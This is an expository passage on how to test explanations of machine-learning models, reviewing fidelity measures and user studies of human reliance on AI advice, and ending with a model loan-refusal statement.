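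Even an accurate fidelity score doesn't measure how well a surrogate predicts real outcomes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted weighted sums to neural networks as surrogates and scored their fidelity by the fraction of variance they explained in the networks' outputs. Natural language autoencoders use the same measure, but not on outputs. For a network that predicts medical insurance costs, the surrogate's fidelity was 0.92. On a similar scale for predicting the real costs, the network scored 0.87, a weighted sum fitted directly to the data scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored 0.67.

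The 0.67 is suspiciously low. If both weighted sums were the best possible fits to the same data, a simple correction to the network could remove error equal to the 0.11 gap between them, raising its score from 0.87 to an implausible 0.98. More likely, the surrogate fell short of the best fit, or the fitting and test data differed. But Eshbaugh's main point doesn't depend on that figure. The network outperforms every weighted sum, and no weighted sum can reproduce whatever gives it that advantage, so the advantage must lie in the 8% that the surrogate misses.

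His experiment with California house prices is more convincing. He trained a network on only the middle 80% of homes by income, then tested the network and its surrogate on the rest as well.

| Homes, by income | Surrogate's fidelity to network | Network's typical error | Surrogate's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

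For the highest incomes, the surrogate followed the network as closely as it did for the middle group, but the network's own predictions were much worse. Fidelity measures agreement with the network, so it doesn't show whether the network is right. For the lowest incomes, the surrogate barely described the network, and someone who saw only the figure for the middle group would not know this.

The hospital should therefore report results, including the model's accuracy, separately for each clinic, age group and sex. It should also repeat the analysis with different samples of X-rays and different random settings, and report the range of results. An explanation fails this step if its errors are mainly in the cases its reader cares about, or if a different sample gives a different explanation.

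| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction written in advance | That some result would count against the explanation | That the explanation is right |
| Null model | That the method produces convincing results where there is nothing to explain | Which of the methods that pass is best |
| Planted cause | Whether the method finds a known cause and how often it raises false alarms | Whether it would find a cause of a kind nobody has planted |
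| Deletion, with random deletions for comparison | Whether the highlighted part affects this network's output more than other parts do | Whether the effect comes from lost information or an unfamiliar input |
| Removal and retraining | Whether the deleted parts held information that a new network needs | What the original network used |
| Internal intervention | Whether a component affects the output as predicted | Whether other components could do the same job |
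| Search for rivals | Which explanations the evidence cannot separate | That no rival exists outside those considered |
| Fidelity score, by group | How closely the explanation matches the network, and for whom | Whether the network is right, or whether its internal steps match the explanation |

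## Testing whether people understand the explanation

An explanation can pass every test against the network and still leave its reader with a false belief. Suppose a bank truthfully tells an applicant that its model refused her because she recently became self-employed. She may conclude that the model refuses all self-employed people and give up her business, even though the model would approve her after two years of self-employment. Someone has to ask her what she believes to discover this mistake, because running the model again can't reveal it.

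### What to ask

People who understand an explanation can apply it to cases it doesn't mention. These questions test whether people can do this for the loan model, which approves people who earn more than £30,000 unless they became self-employed in the past two years.

| Test | Question | Good answer | What a bad answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | What will the model decide about someone who earns £45,000 and has been self-employed for five years? | It will approve them | "Refuse": the reader thinks the rule covers all self-employed people |
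| Effect of a change | You earn £45,000 and went freelance last year. Would a pay rise have helped? | No | "Yes": the reader thinks income was part of the reason |
| Spotting errors | The model refused a dentist who earns £120,000 and bought her own practice last year. Is she really a bad risk? | Probably not | "Yes": the reader takes the model's rule for a fact about the world |
| Reliance | Which refusals should a loan officer check by hand? | Those of recently self-employed people | "None": the reader trusts the model everywhere |

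The choice of test cases matters as much as the wording. A reader who knows only the income rule would easily pass a test on randomly chosen applicants, but would get about 60% right if half the applicants were recently self-employed.

Some people would guess well without any explanation, so the tester also needs a randomly assigned comparison group that sees only the model's decisions. Another group can get a false explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the explanations of an AI's recommended doses in ten cases without telling the doctors. If readers do as well with a shuffled explanation as with the real one, the real one's content isn't helping them.

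Reliance is the hardest of these to score, because overall accuracy can hide a problem. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice that is right with probability $p$. People accept right advice with probability $a_R$ and wrong advice with probability $a_W$, and choose the other answer whenever they reject it. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a_R+(1-p)(1-a_W)$$

The figures below are invented.

| | Accept right advice | Accept wrong advice | Accuracy if AI is right 84% of the time | Accuracy if AI is right 50% of the time |
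|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 50% | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 60% | 86.2% | 67.5% |
| Informative explanation | 90% | 30% | 86.8% | 80.0% |

Both explanations raise accuracy by about three points when the AI is usually right. The persuasive one does this only by making people more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether or not it is right. If the AI is then used on cases it handles badly, such as patients from a different hospital, people who see the persuasive explanation do worse than people who see no explanation. Experiments should therefore report how often people accept right advice separately from how often they accept wrong advice.

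### Why ratings are no substitute

Many studies ask people whether they found an explanation clear, useful or trustworthy. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies typically measure one of three things: how well people do a task, whether they know when to trust the model, or how much they say they understand and trust it. Only the last comes from ratings, which are by far the easiest to collect. In a user study of *MetaExplainer* (2025), a system that offers several types of explanation, more than 90% of the 20 participants responded positively about trust and curiosity, though the scoring seems to have counted "neutral" as positive. These figures don't show whether any participant could have predicted what the AI would do next.

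Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *What do algorithms explain?* that people may also trust a model because of its past performance or its makers' reputation. A good explanation of a bad model should lower trust, as it did in the husky-and-wolf experiment, so more trust isn't always a good result.

Even within one experiment, people's ratings of an AI's help can differ from how well they perform with it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether beer reviews were positive with an AI's help. When the AI's answers came with explanations chosen by an expert, 70% of people found its help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answers and its confidence in them. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke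 and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers forced people to think before they used an explanation, for example by making them wait for it. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

### Small gains on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles and gives the best current estimate of how explanations affect people's decisions. People given an AI's advice and an explanation did better than people with no help, but most of the improvement came from the advice. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, adding an explanation to the advice improved performance only slightly. The gains tended to be larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the true gain may be even smaller. Attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases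 did not differ significantly in how much they helped.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and it might have come from practice, since the surgeons always took the conditions in that order. The review also mentions a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps highly for trust and understandability, but a survey can't show whether the heatmaps made their diagnoses more accurate.

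Haag's analysis covers only tasks in which people choose from fixed options, so it provides little evidence about a chatbot's open-ended advice. Its average also combines helpful and harmful effects of explanations, and the individual experiments show why the effects differed.

### Seeing the whole model and missing its mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used an explanation that had to be faithful because it showed the model itself. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that takes a weighted sum of facts about each apartment. Some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the model's predictions. The model used either two facts (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and both versions predicted the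 same rounded price for ordinary apartments.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After ten practice apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each new apartment, then saw its prediction $m$ and estimated the real price. If $u_m$ is a participant's guess about the model and $u_a$ is their estimate of the price, then

$$\text{simulation error}=|m-u_m|\qquad\qquad \text{deviation}=|m-u_a|$$

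People who could see the two-fact model's weights guessed its predictions most accurately, so in that sense they understood it best. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box did, although the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with one bathroom. People who could see the model's weights had enough information to notice the problem, but they corrected the price less than people who could not see them. The researchers found the same result with another 750 people after scaling the prices down to typical American levels.

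Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment, and that having just guessed the model's high price pulled their own estimates upwards. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model, and seeing the weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth, 800 people skipped the guessing step and the harm came back, so guessing can't have been the only cause. The harm disappeared among those who also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

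Good simulation therefore doesn't guarantee that people will spot errors, and a tester has to measure both. This doesn't necessarily count against Rudin's case for readable models. Doctors caught the asthma rule because they could read it and were examining the model for faults, while the people in the apartment study were trying to estimate prices. The researchers themselves found the bathroom problem by reading the weights.

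### Equally persuasive when wrong

Bansal and colleagues noticed that in earlier studies that seemed to show explanations working, the AI was much more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Anything that made people follow the AI's advice more often would have raised their score. Bansal and colleagues therefore recruited 1,626 people for tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, using beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school admission test.

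On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When LIME also highlighted the words that led to the answer, they were right 88% of the time, which is not significantly different.

Average accuracy stayed flat, but on the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people did about 5% better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious. When the AI was unsure, the researchers also added an argument for the second most likely answer. This made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

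No automatic method at the time could explain answers to the law questions, so the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones. These arguments were unrelated to how the AI chose its answers. A chatbot can now write such an argument for any answer it gives, and this experiment suggests readers will find the argument convincing whether or not the answer is right.

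### Professionals misread explanations too

These participants were online workers. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with heart specialists, lists reliance on lay participants and oversimplified tasks as common weaknesses of such research. But the problem also occurs with trained professionals.

MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study in which Harmanpreet Kaur, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 11 machine-learning professionals at Microsoft use two popular explanation tools to examine a model trained on income data from the 1994 US census. The tools helped some participants find missing values in the data. But participants often misread the tools' charts, and some could not say what a chart showed. The tools also made them more willing to put the model into use, even when they felt something was wrong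 or the researchers had altered the output so that it made no sense. Some made up explanations for oddities in the data. About 200 other professionals showed similar confusion in a survey.

Eleven people are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are. A much larger experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether clinicians would catch a biased model. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. They diagnosed two patients without AI help and six with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. A randomly chosen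 group of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. These heatmaps should have made the bias visible. The table shows the change in clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points, from their unaided 73.0%.

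| AI model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have made the loss slightly worse or reversed more than half of it. Because the experiment can't rule out either possibility, it gives hospitals no grounds for treating heatmaps as a safeguard.

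One reason may be that clinicians weren't looking for bias. Two thirds of them did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. In other cases, the explanation may not reveal the mistake. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the main factors behind a model's right and wrong predictions may overlap, in which case the explanation of a wrong prediction looks much like that of a right one.

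### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues think it is often sensible to ignore an explanation, because checking it can take as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

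In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest maze, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and, in an exploratory analysis, also got more answers right. Following a drawn line is quicker than solving a maze of that size alone. Giving the same route in words ("left, up, right…") worked no better than giving no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also made people more careful.

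This is good evidence that explanations can reduce blind acceptance, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer, however the AI found it. A heatmap over a patient's lungs doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia. Explanations of loan decisions are somewhere in between. A loan officer can check "became self-employed 14 months ago" against the form in seconds, but that doesn't show that the model used this fact, or that it should have.

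An explanation also has to contain something the reader doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text, which people find very hard. The explanations had little chance of helping people judge whether a text was positive, because they contained almost no useful information that people lacked.

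Explanations can help experts too. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which domain experts did better when they saw heatmaps along with an AI's predictions than when they saw the predictions alone. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could make each prediction themselves or hand it to an AI. Those who were taught how the AI generally made its predictions became better judges of their own ability, handed over more tasks, and made better choices about which ones to hand over. They received this explanation before the work began, so they didn't have to study the model and a case at the same time.

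### Learning from results

People may need to find out whether an AI's answers were correct before they can make good use of its explanations. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review. That review had found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The typical study gave people about 30 cases and no practice, and only ten studies ever gave them the correct answers.

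The table compares results from studies that used explanations. Hedges' $g$ measures, in standard deviations, how much better people and the AI performed together than the better of the two did alone. A negative value means the combination performed worse than the better one alone.

| Explanations given | Number of results | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without correct answers afterwards | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
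| With correct answers afterwards | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The contrast is large, but no study randomly assigned who saw the correct answers, so the two sets of studies may differ in other ways. The measure also doesn't isolate what the explanations contributed. Bansal and colleagues told participants the correct answer after every case, and the participants beat both the AI and people working alone, but they did equally well without explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld the correct answers after a practice phase, and their explanations still helped. Seeing the correct answers therefore probably helps people learn when to trust an AI, but it doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help and isn't always necessary for one to help.

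Many readers of an explanation will never learn whether the model's decision was right. An applicant who is refused a loan, for example, sees one decision and never finds out whether she would have repaid, so she depends on what the bank writes beside the explanation.

### What to write beside an explanation

The note accompanying an explanation should give the question the explanation answers, the cases it covers, its measured error, what the method cannot show, and a case in which it fails.

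The question matters because readers easily substitute another one. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". For the dentist in the table of test questions, the first has a clear answer, but the second rests on a premise that may be false. The error should be for people like the reader, not an average over all applicants. Describing a specific failure is probably more useful than a general caution that models make mistakes. The warning that worked for Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues named the odd feature of the apartment the participant was looking at.

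The bank must also avoid choosing only the explanations that suit it. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman she needed a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan, and leaves out that the model would have approved her if she were a man. Here is a statement for the applicant who earns £45,000, with invented test results:

> The bank's model refused your application because you became self-employed 14 months ago. This does not mean that you would fail to repay. When the bank reran your application with some details changed, the model approved it with two years of self-employment, and with a permanent job at the same income. It still refused it with a higher income, a different age or a different sex. This explanation covers people who earn more than £30,000 and became self-employed in the past two years. The bank tested it on its last 40 refusals of such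 people by changing only the date they became self-employed, and the model then approved 37 of them. The other three had monthly incomes that varied widely, so waiting may not be enough if your income becomes irregular before you reapply. These tests show how the model responds to different applications. They do not show how it works inside, or whether another equally accurate model would have approved you.

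The statement reveals the bank's two-year limit, and Martens and colleagues say that exposing such private rules is one way an explanation can do harm. But the applicant needs the rule here, because without it she can't know that waiting another ten months would probably be enough.

The bank should then test the statement on people like those who will receive it, with the same questions it would ask about any other explanation. If many of them still expect the model to refuse someone who has been self-employed for five years, the bank should rewrite the statement, even if every sentence in it is true.
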